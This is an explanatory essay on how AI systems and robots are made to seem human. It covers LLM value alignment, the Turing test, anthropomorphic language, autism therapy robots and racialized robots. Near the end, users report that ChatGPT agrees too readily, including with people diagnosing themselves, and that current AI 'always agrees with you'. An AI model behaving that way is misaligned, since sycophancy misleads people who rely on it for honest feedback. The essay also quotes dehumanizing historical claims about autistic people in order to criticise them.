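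Some models lean toward WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) values more than others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the closest to these values. BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, and the Chinese model Qwen were less close. The language in which a model is used also matters. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that steering a model through a country's language brought its opinions closer to that country's in more than 82 percent of 240 tests.

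Studies differ on how evenly models represent groups within a country. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude, were worse at capturing the answers of people over 75, rural residents and people on low incomes. But *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared five models with American opinion and found only small gaps. The models' average match was 85.1 out of 100 for adults under 30 and 82.7 for those 65 and over, and it varied by less than two points across levels of education. The evidence that models follow a Western template is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow a young or highly educated American one.

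All of this concerns what models answer more than how they talk. A chatbot could express the values of a Dutch voter while talking like a cheerful receptionist, and how it talks depends more on what developers do next.

### The raters

After the first stage of training, developers tune the model on sample conversations and on human preferences. Raters compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred, so its behavior also reflects what raters think a good reply sounds like. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) warns that after such tuning nobody can assume a model represents the average of its training text.

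Raters disagree about how emotionally aware and helpful a chatbot's responses are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Black participants rated models' responses as 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Participants in their fifties rated the responses about 41 percent less helpful than younger participants did. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model of ordered ratings, not simple gaps in average scores. They suggest that how emotionally aware a response seems depends partly on who rates it. Several of the makers Rizvi and colleagues interviewed treated emotional responsiveness as a mark of humanness. Two teams with that same aim could hire different raters and end up with chatbots that behave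 differently.

### The test of success

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its written conversation from a person's. Rizvi and colleagues object that the test doesn't specify which humans set the standard. In practice, the standard depends on the person the machine is compared with and on how the judge expects a person to sound.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released a version of the Turing test that follows Turing's design. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the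 time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

GPT-4.5 did well at appearing human only when the researchers prompted it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of the time and LLaMa 38 percent. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The researchers had to work it out for them, and they did so by describing one particular sort of person.

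Most of the interviewed makers had a different person in mind, someone eloquent or perky rather than an introvert who writes in slang. Bergen says that the models won partly by making mistakes as a human would, while the makers counted wrong answers as a malfunction. The whole test also took place in text, which one maker found "overly robotic," yet interrogators still accepted a machine as a person. What seems human evidently depends on the setting, since people expect different things from a stranger in a chat window than from an assistant in a medical app.

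Familiarity may matter as well. Undergraduates at the university were slightly better at spotting the machine than participants recruited online, and the researchers suggest that the students could ask each other about campus life and other shared experiences. If so, a real person from somewhere else would have a harder time convincing them that he or she was human. Bergen now says that the test, which once measured intelligence, increasingly measures "humanlikeness". More exactly, it measures how well a machine or a person matches a particular judge's idea of a human.

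### Nineteen ways for text to seem human

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the words that make chatbots seem human-like, using public reports of conversations with them. The researchers gathered 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts from 2022 to 2024, in which someone had described a system's output as human-like or as harmful. From these they took 395 cases, each with one user message and the reply. At least two researchers marked every phrase in a reply that anyone might plausibly see as human-like. The team worked through the sources ten at a time until they found no new kinds of expression, and sorted the results into 19 types.

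Some types of human-like behavior are obvious, such as claims to have emotions, a body or a relationship with the user. Others had previously received little attention, including expressions of vulnerability ("Please don't judge me") and of a right to privacy. Agreeable replies can seem human because they follow a social script, but rude replies can also seem human because they break it. Expressing uncertainty may stop users from relying too heavily on an answer, but it also suggests that the chatbot has a mind that knows its own limits.

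Telling users that they are talking to a machine is a standard remedy for anthropomorphism, but the sentence "I'm just an AI" also suggests a speaker that knows what it is and how it differs from other beings. DeVrio and colleagues argue that such apparent self-assessment can itself seem human. In one of their cases, Meta's chatbot wrote, "Haha, I'm just an AI," and went on to deny having sinister intentions like those in the television series *Black Mirror*. The laugh and the apparent grasp of the reference made the disclaimer less effective. The sentence still tells users something true, and it is surely less misleading than a chatbot's claim to have a child.

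The taxonomy is a list of possibilities, as the researchers deliberately interpreted the cases generously and did not test which expressions affect readers or how strongly. All five researchers were used to standard American English and worked only with English examples, so what stood out to them as human may not stand out in other dialects or languages. They also hold that all language is human because people produced it and interpret it. On that view, a designer's choice of words can make a chatbot's text seem more or less human but cannot make it entirely non-human.

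### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, turned "more or less" into a number. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said." For a text *s*, the score is

HumT(*s*) = log { [P("He said" + *s*) + P("She said" + *s*)] / P("It said" + *s*) }

P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole string. The researchers use only the first 300 characters of the text, compute each probability 100 times, and average the results.

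Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 6 in a million, "She said Hello!" 4 in a million and "It said Hello!" 2 in a million. The ratio is (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6, so "Hello!" has a human-like tone. If the three figures for a line of computer code were 1, 1 and 4, the ratio would be 0.5 and the score about −0.7. People write "he said" much more often than "it said," which raises the score of any text, so zero is not a natural border between human and non-human. Four students who knew the project labeled samples of text by hand, and their labels tended to agree with the sign of the score. Even so, comparing the scores of two texts is safer than drawing conclusions from the score of one.

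The researchers measured other qualities the same way, using different phrases. They compared "she said" with "he said" to measure femininity, and "he commanded," "he proclaimed" and "he demanded" with "he pleaded," "he mentioned" and "he asked" to measure status. In chatbot output, a more human-like tone correlated with social closeness (0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80). Cheng and colleagues warn that friendly, servile chatbots could reinforce the stereotype of women as helpers.

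These correlations reflect associations that GPT-2 learned from human writing. They do not show that women or people of low status write in a more human-like way. A question such as "How do you manage your time?" scores low on status because it follows more naturally after "asked" than after "commanded," even though a chief executive could have written it. Since GPT-2 produces every score, any quirk in the model could affect several scores at once.

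Chatbots' replies scored lower on HumT than people's replies to the same prompts but higher than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the human-like tone comes from tuning, not from the original training text. The comparison is not quite fair, because a lot of web text isn't conversation. The raters are also unlikely to be the cause, because the replies people chose in the preference data were on average *less* human-like than the ones they rejected, even in datasets made for tuning models. The sample conversations, or a company's decision to present its product as a friendly assistant, may matter more.

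The preference for a less human-like tone was consistent but small. In the dataset with the largest gap, the two average scores were 0.08 and 0.04, a difference of about 4 percent in the underlying ratio. That dataset, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, showed no significant differences by race, gender, age or experience with language models. The analysis did not compare participants by neurotype. The preference was reversed for greetings and in the chat portion of RewardBench, a standard evaluation, where the answer marked correct might open with "Sure, I can help with that!" while the rejected one simply answers the question. That portion makes up a quarter of the overall score, so developers who aim for a high score may build in a more human-like tone than most users prefer.

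### From scoring text to ranking people

DeVrio and colleagues worry that if more emotional language is described as more human, people may conclude that less emotional language is less human. They ask, "what then of the people who use less emotional language?"

The first half of that conclusion follows from using a graded scale, because rating one text as more human-like than another means rating the other as less human-like. Anyone who publishes a scale of human-like tone has therefore rated plain, analytical writing as less human-like, whether or not they say so. An ungraded claim such as "Whoever wrote this love letter is human" implies nothing about people who don't write love letters.

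Readers may use tone as a clue to whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If 30 of 50 human texts are emotional but only 10 of 50 machine texts are, an emotional text has a 75 percent chance of having a human author (30 out of 40), and an unemotional one has a 33 percent chance (20 out of 60). If emotion counts as evidence for a human author, its absence has to count as evidence against one. These percentages measure the reader's uncertainty about the author, not how human the author is. For the 20 unemotional texts written by people, the figure rises from 33 to 100 percent once the reader learns who wrote them.

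Applying HumT's scores to people requires two more assumptions. The first is that a person has the same score as their writing. But HumT scores a string of characters, and the same programmer may write a line of code in the morning and "I love you" in the evening. The second is that a higher score means more humanity in the sense that matters for how we treat someone. HumT's own results make that hard to believe. If they ranked people, those who give orders would be less human than those who plead, and a judge reading a verdict would rank below a customer service agent. No one who ranks people by their humanity, including Morton, would accept that order.

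The odd result makes sense given Haslam's two ideas of humanness. HumT follows the idea that includes warmth, and analytical language lowers a text's score. A scale built on the other idea, which includes reason, could rank the same texts in nearly the opposite order. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that tone is only one side of human-likeness and say that HumT is not meant for claims about how particular individuals speak.

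People may draw the inference anyway, and even careful writers come close to it. In the same work, Cheng and colleagues write that human-like tone "reflects the language of women and low-status groups," but they measured the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to different speakers. Finding out whether ordinary users go further, and think less of a person who writes plainly, would take experiments that neither the taxonomy nor HumT included.

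Some people already change how they write so that readers won't mistake their work for AI output. Naba Rizvi, the interview study's first author, grew up in four cultures and describes herself as neurodivergent. In the preface to her doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) says that she did not use AI to write it but that a detection tool might classify it as AI-written. She has started to censor her own prose and choose simpler words to sound more "human."

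## Autistic people and the robots built to teach them social norms

By the 1970s, autism researchers were describing autistic people as less than fully human. In *After you hit a child, you can't just get up and leave* (Chance, 1974), a magazine interview, the psychologist Ivar Lovaas said that autistic children have hair, a nose and a mouth but "are not people in the psychological sense." He described his work as "constructing a person" out of raw materials. He rewarded the behavior he wanted and punished the behavior he didn't, sometimes with spanking or electric shocks.

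Botha (2021), in *Academic, Activist, or Advocate?*, quotes this passage together with Lovaas's remark that people seem to be "no more than objects" to autistic children. The quotation joins two separate answers, one about symptoms and one about training parents as therapists, but it doesn't distort either of them. Lovaas seems to contradict the passage when he says in the same interview that the best thing is to treat these children "like people." He had just explained that he learned this by hitting a girl who was banging her head on a steel cabinet, as he would have hit his own child. Some of his patients had bitten through their own flesh, and hospitals had tied some of them to their beds for years. Stopping the self-injury gave them real freedom, but that doesn't mean they weren't people before he stopped it.

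### From a failed test to a missing mind

The most influential account of what autistic people lack is less crude. In 1985 the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues proposed that autistic children have an impaired "theory of mind," the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In the best-known test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who points to the box has not taken into account that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

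Failing this test shows difficulty with one kind of reasoning, but according to Rizvi, autism researchers concluded that autistic children lack a theory of mind, which they treated as a "quintessential" human trait. Earlier work had asked whether chimpanzees have one.

In *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) takes the argument further. If people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place, then someone who cannot understand others may not understand themselves either. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé drew this conclusion in 1999, writing in a passage Botha quotes that autistic people "may know as little about their own minds" as about anyone else's. They presented it as an extension of the theory, but it is a weak one, since a person can know that a noise hurts without being able to guess whether it hurts the person next to them.

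Researchers who accept this conclusion also have a reason not to consult autistic people. Keyes examined 82 papers on diagnosing autism with machine learning. One referred to the parents as the "participants," although its data covered autistic people up to age 17. Botha, who is autistic and studies autism, met the same attitude at a conference, where a delegate worried that Botha might be biased but thought the research should be fine if non-autistic supervisors checked it.

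Botha collects other passages from the autism literature. Michael Tomasello and colleagues wrote in 2005 that apes and autistic children have less motivation or capacity than non-autistic children to "share things psychologically with others." A 2016 paper argued that autistic people are less "domesticated," citing the shape of their ears and their teeth. In 2008 the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum argued that a community of autistic people could not exist because its members would lack theory of mind.

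Some of these claims are worse than others. Comparing children with apes on one capacity is legitimate science, and Tomasello and colleagues hedged their answer. Barnbaum's claim is false, because autistic people run organizations together, and Botha's doctoral research measured how connected they feel to an autistic community. Botha reads another passage, from 2012, as saying that autistic people have integrity equal to that of animals, but the wording is ambiguous and may instead compare them with environmentalists who defend animals. Botha came across all these passages while studying, so they show that journals and publishers printed such claims, but not how common the claims were.

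Comparisons with machines are often meant kindly. Keyes discusses Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label data for AI systems. Its founders, who have autistic relatives, wanted to create jobs, and they praised autistic workers' aptitude for doing repetitive tasks "month after month." Keyes thinks this sounds more like a description of machines than of people. The praise does resemble the newspaper's admiration for Westinghouse's dependable electrons, though some of Daivergent's workers may well enjoy the work and be good at it.

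### What happens in a session

Many robot programs for autistic children use techniques from applied behavior analysis (ABA), the kind of therapy Lovaas helped to establish. Roderick (2024), in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, explains the reasoning. Therapists give children a repertoire of neurotypical behaviors in a teaching setting, and the children are then supposed to carry these over into everyday life. The robot is there to help with the transfer. An exercise in eye contact would go roughly like this:

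1. A therapist or researcher picks a behavior to increase, in this case looking at a partner's face. This choice assumes that a child who looks away is doing something wrong.
2. The robot prompts the child, for instance by calling the child's name, and waits. The length of the wait sets how quickly a person ought to respond.
3. If the child looks, the robot gives a reward, such as praise or a song. A child who listens while looking at the floor gets nothing.
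4. Someone counts the looks, often from a video recording, and compares the total with earlier sessions. More looking counts as progress, however the child felt while doing it.

Lovaas himself gave a reason to doubt the third step. He believed an autistic child may focus so hard on a speaker's moving lips that they do not hear the words. If he was right, rewarding a child for watching a face could make listening harder.

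*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious objection. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or even painful, yet training it is the most common use of these robots. Hundt and colleagues regard this as training in masking, which research has linked to poor mental health. They think the known harms should rule out most robotics research that encourages masking.

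Other targets are easier to defend. Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, list a Dutch trial that measured how often children asked questions unprompted and an Italian trial that taught children to recognize emotions. Someone's idea of normal behavior influenced those choices too, but a child who asks more questions at least gets more answers. Theory of mind has itself become a target, and a trial in the ISRCTN registry compares robot-assisted theory of mind training with traditional training.

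### The robot as a teacher of humanness

Williams (2021), in *I, Misfit*, points out that robots are an odd choice to teach autistic children social norms. Popular stories portray autistic people as misfit androids, and diagnostic measures reinforce this by listing monotonous speech, jerky movements and overly logical thinking. Yet roboticists offer machines with the same monotonous speech and jerky movements as a treatment for autistic children's social development. Williams also connects this research with the discredited theories of Bruno Bettelheim, who compared autistic children to an "empty fortress."

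Rizvi, drawing on Williams, argues that people treat neurotypical social behavior as part of being human. On this view, a robot that demonstrates that behavior and corrects an autistic child is helping the child move toward "humanness," which implies that the machine is already closer to being human than the child is.

That conclusion does not follow from the teaching alone. A metronome can teach a pianist to keep time without anyone concluding that it is more musical than the pianist. But people already call autistic people robotic, and Lovaas openly described his therapy as building a person. So the argument has some force where a program's designers treat the target behavior as a mark of humanity, and much less where they treat it as a useful skill. Nobody seems to have tested whether these sessions lead children, parents or therapists to think of autistic people as less human.

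### Whom the researchers asked

Rizvi and co-authors reviewed 142 papers from 2016 to 2022 on robots for autistic users, and presented the results in 2024 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. In UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong*, Rizvi says that nearly 90 percent of the researchers never asked autistic people whether they needed the technology. The review itself makes a slightly different claim, that nearly 90 percent of the papers did not include autistic people's input in the design. Only 17.7 percent ignored their perspectives at every stage, relying instead on therapists, caretakers or special educators. Most teams evidently heard from autistic people at some point, but usually too late to affect the design.

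More than nine in ten papers applied what disability scholars call the medical model, which treats autism as a disorder to diagnose, treat or cure. (Rizvi reports 93.5 percent, or 129 papers, but 129 out of 142 is about 91 percent.) About 6 percent applied the social model, which attributes disability to a lack of access and treats autism as a difference. The first figure is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the reviewers automatically counted any paper about diagnosis, therapy or skills training as following the medical model. That would include a paper about a robot that helped autistic adults practice for job interviews at their own request.

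Seventy-six studies used human-like robots, mostly as mentors. Only 13.9 percent of studies used robots without human-like features, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer them. Fifteen studies used animal-like robots as mentors, and Rizvi objects to these as well because they suggest that animals have better social skills than autistic children. If human-like and animal-like teachers are both demeaning, the objection is to making a robot the teacher, and changing its appearance will not help much.

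The samples were narrow as well. Eighty-six percent of the studies included no adults. Only 55 papers reported their participants' gender, and just 12 had about the same proportion of girls and women as the diagnosed population. One study of how age affects the way a robot learns from people compared autistic children with non-autistic children and adults, but included no autistic adults.

Hundt and colleagues compared 12 reviews of autism robots, all published since 2020, with what autistic people want from research. Autistic people in Scotland had ranked 25 possible research topics for another team. Mental health and well-being came first, followed by diagnosis and the support that follows it. Treatments and interventions came 24th. Only one of the 12 reviews took such priorities seriously, and its researchers had produced it with autistic people.

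Autistic people may still want help with social situations even though they gave research on interventions a low rank. The category combines ABA with ordinary social skills training, which some adults want for employment, an area that ranked sixth. A national ranking also can't show what would help a particular four-year-old who doesn't speak. But researchers who say they are helping autistic people should explain why they mostly work on something that autistic people ranked near the bottom.

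Hundt and colleagues imagine a robot that treats "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder," whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk. They decide not to design it because neurotypical readers might find it hurtful. They invite other roboticists to show autistic people the same consideration.

### What the children gained

The robots may still work. Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of robot programs for autistic children and teenagers, including 17 randomized trials, and combined the results of 12 of those trials. Robots improved social functioning by an effect size of 0.35, which means children in the robot groups scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in a robot group did better than about 64 percent of the comparison children. The gain is modest, and the 95 percent confidence interval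 ran from 0.09 to 0.61, so the true effect could be almost nothing or fairly substantial.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 7 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| Emotional | 2 | 0.63 | −1.43 to 2.69 |
| Motor | 3 | −0.10 | −1.08 to 0.89 |

Nobody knows yet whether robots improve emotional or motor outcomes. Kouroupa and colleagues write that they did not, but those results come from only two and three trials respectively, with wide intervals. Across all 40 studies, the average sample was about ten autistic children. The reviewers rated only seven studies as strong, 16 as moderate and 17 as weak. Some comparison groups worked with a human therapist, while others were on a waiting list, which is much easier for a robot to outperform.

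HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) describes two later, larger trials that the psychologist Daniel David and colleagues published in Science Robotics in December 2025. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions in a clinic, and those who worked with a robot did as well as those who had conventional treatment. The second trial found similar results with 63 slightly older children, who attended five sessions in a more everyday setting.

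According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), neither trial had a group that received no therapy, so the children might have improved just as much by getting older. The robots clearly increased engagement in the first trial, but the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, so a child who enjoyed the session without doing either would have scored as unengaged.

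Robots sometimes appear to do better than human therapists. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports a study in which children in the robot group improved more in communication and social interaction than children who had a comparable program with a therapist. *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026) found that four children looked at a robot more often and for longer than at their instructor, and all four preferred the robot's sessions. Their preference matters in itself, but it is weak evidence of social progress, since a child may look at a robot because doing so involves no social demands.

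The gains matter most if they last when the robot is gone. *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) notes that reviews consistently report limited transfer to everyday settings, but it cites more encouraging results for adults. Job interview training with android robots reduced anxiety and improved performance, and another program helped autistic adults deal with interruptions at work. In both cases, the practice closely resembled the situation the person was preparing for.

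Robots might still be worthwhile if they saved therapists' time, but the children in David's clinic trial had a human mediator as well as a robot. Hundt and colleagues cite a study of care robots in Japan in which every machine meant to reduce staff workload added to it.

### Plain machines and human-like ones

Rizvi and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that were not human-like, while human-like ones can make other users more satisfied. A designer who follows the average user's taste may therefore build something that autistic users like less. Autistic users also have many opinions about what the machine should do, and a designer can't infer much about those from their preferences about appearance.

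Many autistic people value chatbots for advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) describes a study in which autistic participants preferred a chatbot to a human advisor on questions about workplace communication. They liked its structured answers, its convenience and its "earnest" tone. A developer might call structured answers robotic, but earnestness is a human quality, so these participants were not simply choosing a plain machine over a human-like one.

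In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr about autism and ChatGPT. Some autistic users were relieved that they didn't have to mask, because the chatbot would not take offense at a blunt reply. One, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a request for help and got it. Others had ChatGPT soften their emails to colleagues or explain confusing messages. The user quoted in the title used ChatGPT this way "to sound less like an AI."

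That help can become a problem. One user came to run every email through ChatGPT and felt that algorithms had taken over dealing with other people, which the user called the "ultimate masking." Other posts warned that the chatbot agrees too readily, including with people trying to diagnose themselves. People who post about ChatGPT are not typical of autistic people, and the study can't show how many users have either experience.

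Zohar and colleagues asked five autistic men in Israel, aged 18 to 52, what a robot for social practice should be like. They wanted a private rehearsal partner that would argue with them, unlike current AI, which one of them said "always agrees with you, always apologises." They also wanted to change its age, gender and manner, and one suggested practicing with an 80-year-old Polish man from Ramat Gan. In these ways they wanted the robot to be very human-like, but they also wanted blunt feedback that none of them would give a friend. One thought a robot could give it because it has no fears or feelings.

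Their wishes don't fully match either side of the argument about therapy. The group wanted feedback on skills including eye contact, which Hundt and colleagues would mostly stop robots from teaching. One man rejected scores altogether, while another preferred numbers, which a developer in Rizvi's interviews had replaced because they felt "unnatural." The men agreed that the robot should stay out of real encounters such as dates. One worried about the impression that a little robot whispering in his ear would make. Several insisted that the robot should gradually become unnecessary, like training wheels on a bicycle. Five men in one 90-minute session can't speak for autistic adults, let alone for women or children, but their answers show how much a design team can miss by not asking.

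*SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) describes an existing web application for this kind of practice. Autistic users choose a scenario such as ordering food, rehearse it with a chatbot, and receive feedback tailored to "ASD communication goals" (ASD is autism spectrum disorder). The developer still decides what counts as communicating well. The men in Israel proposed that users state their own goal before each session, such as coming across as reliable to an interviewer. The feedback would then measure them against something they had chosen. But the robot would still have to predict what makes an interviewer see someone as reliable, and if interviewers expect eye contact, the robot will end up recommending it.

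## Race, gender and dialect in machines made to look or sound human

One of the men in Israel wanted a robot that could play an elderly Polish man. Such a robot would need an age, a gender, an ethnic background and presumably an accent. Most machines acquire such traits without users asking for them. A robot is racialized if its color, features, voice or name leads people to assign it a race, whatever its designers intended.

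### How a machine gets a race

In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow (2019) argues that robots can have a race even though they have no ancestors, because human races don't rest on ancestry either. He follows the social constructionist view that people belong to a race because others recognize them as members and treat them accordingly. On this view, a robot that people treat the same way also has a race, although it has no life history and no experience of racism. Experimenters have tested the narrower claim that people sort robots by race and act on it, which can be accepted without accepting that robots actually have a race.

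Color is the most obvious racial cue in a machine, but names work too. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal cite research on virtual agents in which the name Jake suggests a white man, Darnell a Black man and Antonio a Hispanic one. Sparrow adds facial features, accents and jobs as cues. For example, where one group does most of the cleaning, people may assign that group's race to a cleaning robot.

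For a chatbot, the main cue is how it uses language. *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes a system that adds dialect as a separate step, translating a finished reply into African American English, a variety with its own grammar that most Black Americans speak. Spoken versions also get an accent. The reply already has a dialect before the translation, though it can seem to have none. Cave and Dihal quote Mark Marino, who says that ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, used "standard white middle-class English," which passed for language without any culture.

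Companies also leave dialects out on purpose. Cave and Dihal retell a story from the scholar Ruha Benjamin about a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. After his team had covered Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, he asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market." Benjamin also describes a Black computer scientist who gave his app a white voice so as not to "create friction." He seems to have expected prejudice from his users without sharing it, so a machine's voice doesn't always reflect what its maker thinks a person sounds like.

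### Why so many intelligent machines look white

Cave and Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as white, in color and in ethnicity. Kismet, the robot head from the mind perception surveys, had blue eyes, light brown eyebrows and pink ears. White actors play nearly all of Hollywood's androids. The only Hispanic robot Cave and Dihal could find, Bender Rodríguez from the cartoon *Futurama*, was made in a factory in Mexico, but a white actor voices him.

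Sparrow sorted 125 humanoid robots in a research database by color. Eighty-two were entirely or almost entirely white, and another eight mostly white. Sixteen were silver, fourteen had a bright color, two were gray, and three were mainly black or brown. The count dates from 2019, so it doesn't include humanoids released since then.

The simplest explanation for why intelligent machines are portrayed as white is that mostly white industries treat whiteness as normal without noticing it. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because the same industries have often drawn aliens as non-white. Ming the Merciless, the villain of the 1934 comic *Flash Gordon*, is a caricature of an East Asian tyrant. Cave and Dihal also suggest that Western culture has long attributed intelligence, professional skill and power mainly to white people, so machines with those qualities are imagined as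 white. Their third explanation is that white robot servants let white people imagine a life of leisure without the women of color who now do much of the housework.

It is hard to say what sort of white robot would count against these two explanations, because the first fits a white machine that conquers humanity and the second fits one that cleans floors. A more ordinary possibility is that white plastic looks clean and futuristic. Sparrow suspects this is why engineers choose it, but he points out that the science fiction behind this taste also left people of color out of the future. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that they are interpreting images, and they say all three explanations need more research.

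Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked Cave and Dihal to consider how whiteness combines with gender and with the job a machine is meant to do. Ava, the main android in the film *Ex Machina*, is white, but the film also has a silent android servant with Asian features. In their reply, *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal argue that such machines can be varied without being diverse, because white machines, like white characters, get a wide range of roles while nonwhite ones get a few stereotyped roles. This theory is better than their original one because it predicts which machines get which roles, and that prediction could be checked by counting roles.

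Cave and Dihal suggest that white images of AI could do three kinds of harm. The images could influence whom technology companies hire. They could also direct public concern toward white professionals who may lose their jobs, even though automated decisions are likely to hurt marginalized groups more. The third harm is the closest to dehumanization. A white machine may seem to rank above people of color, which would give its decisions about them extra authority. Cave and Dihal present this as speculation. An experiment could test it by having machines of different colors give the same advice about the same Black applicant.

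### Shooting at robots

The best-known experiments on racialized robots use a test from research on police shootings. In the 2002 original, participants saw pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and quicker to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men. In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) mixed such pictures with images of Nao, a small humanoid robot, recolored in the skin tones of Black and white people. Participants showed this bias toward both the people and the robots. Cave and Dihal report that when the researchers asked about the robots' race, 53 to 70 percent of participants named the race that matched the robot's color, while only 7 to 20 percent chose "does not apply."

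Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, suspected that the earlier study's procedure had prompted participants to think about race. Participants had rated Black and white Americans before the game, and then saw both people and robots in the same task. In Ogunyale and colleagues' own pilot study, which left out such reminders, a robot's skin color did not significantly affect how people judged its emotions.

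*Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) responded by removing the people from the game and asking about race only afterward. The 106 American participants still showed a bias, but it was tiny. In the first half of the game, they took an average of 638 milliseconds to spare an unarmed dark robot and 633 to spare an unarmed light one. In the second half, the figures were 627 and 619. They shot armed robots of both colors equally fast, and the robot's color had no significant effect on their mistakes.

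A second experiment, with 312 people, added a brown robot. The bias was no longer statistically significant, and Addison and colleagues suggest that a wider range of robot colors might reduce prejudice toward robots. The evidence for this is thin. If color made no difference, a pattern as strong as the one they found would turn up about 7 percent of the time. That falls just short of the usual standard for significance, but it doesn't show that the bias was gone. People still took longer to spare the dark version of one of the three robot models, a toy called Robosapien. The average times were also less precise than in the first experiment, because each participant saw each combination of color and object only 10 times instead of 32.

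Adding the brown robot changed how people classified the dark one. In the first experiment 47 percent called the dark robot Black, but in the second only 28 percent did. Perhaps participants had the same prejudices as before but were less sure of the robot's race.

None of these experiments shows that robots change how people treat other people. Participants already had a bias against Black people and extended it to robots. To test whether robots affect the treatment of humans, researchers would have to let people play against robots and then measure how they respond to humans. Soon after the racist attack in New Zealand in March 2019, Bartneck said on the Human-Robot Interaction podcast (*Robots And Racism*, 2019) that "our study seems trivial" compared with the damage racism does among humans.

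### Comments on three androids

In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) collected the YouTube comments on three videos of androids that look like women and, for comparison, on three videos of famous women. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanizing if it treated its target as an object, used a racial stereotype, or was abusive.

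| Racial appearance | Android | Dehumanizing comments | Woman | Dehumanizing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | 42% of 90 | Beyoncé Knowles | 11% of 181 |
| White | Nadine | 18% of 162 | Cameron Diaz | 13% of 122 |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36% of 76 | Liu Wen | 17% of 46 |

The gaps between the androids are large, but the comparison uses only one video of one robot for each race. Bina48, modeled on an African American woman named Bina Rothblatt, is only a talking head, so commenters may have been reacting to more than its color. The coding rule also widens the gap because it counts racial stereotypes as dehumanizing, and commenters have fewer of them to use on a robot that looks white.

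The comparison with the women is even weaker. Beyoncé received the smallest share of dehumanizing comments in the study, presumably more because her fans were commenting than because YouTube lacks racism. Strait and colleagues acknowledge that celebrities may attract kinder comments than other women would.

They also note that, strictly speaking, nobody can dehumanize a robot, because it has no humanity to deny. Any harm would fall on people, such as a Black woman who reads the comments or women the commenters later meet, but the study did not follow either group.

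### Female machines and service

Strait and colleagues chose female androids partly because of their earlier work, which examined about 2,000 comments on 24 robots. More than 40 percent of the comments about female androids were abusive. The researchers also cite a 2008 classroom study in which more than 38 percent of the adolescent students abused a female on-screen teaching agent, often in sexual terms. In other research, people talking to a genderless machine assigned it a female gender, apparently to make it easier to abuse.

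Companies have often given female traits to machines that take orders. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) names Siri and Microsoft's Cortana as examples, and connects them with films in which female AI serves a male master. In 2021, Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and let them choose a voice. Some machines that do routine work have male voices, such as the cold-calling AI "Daniel".

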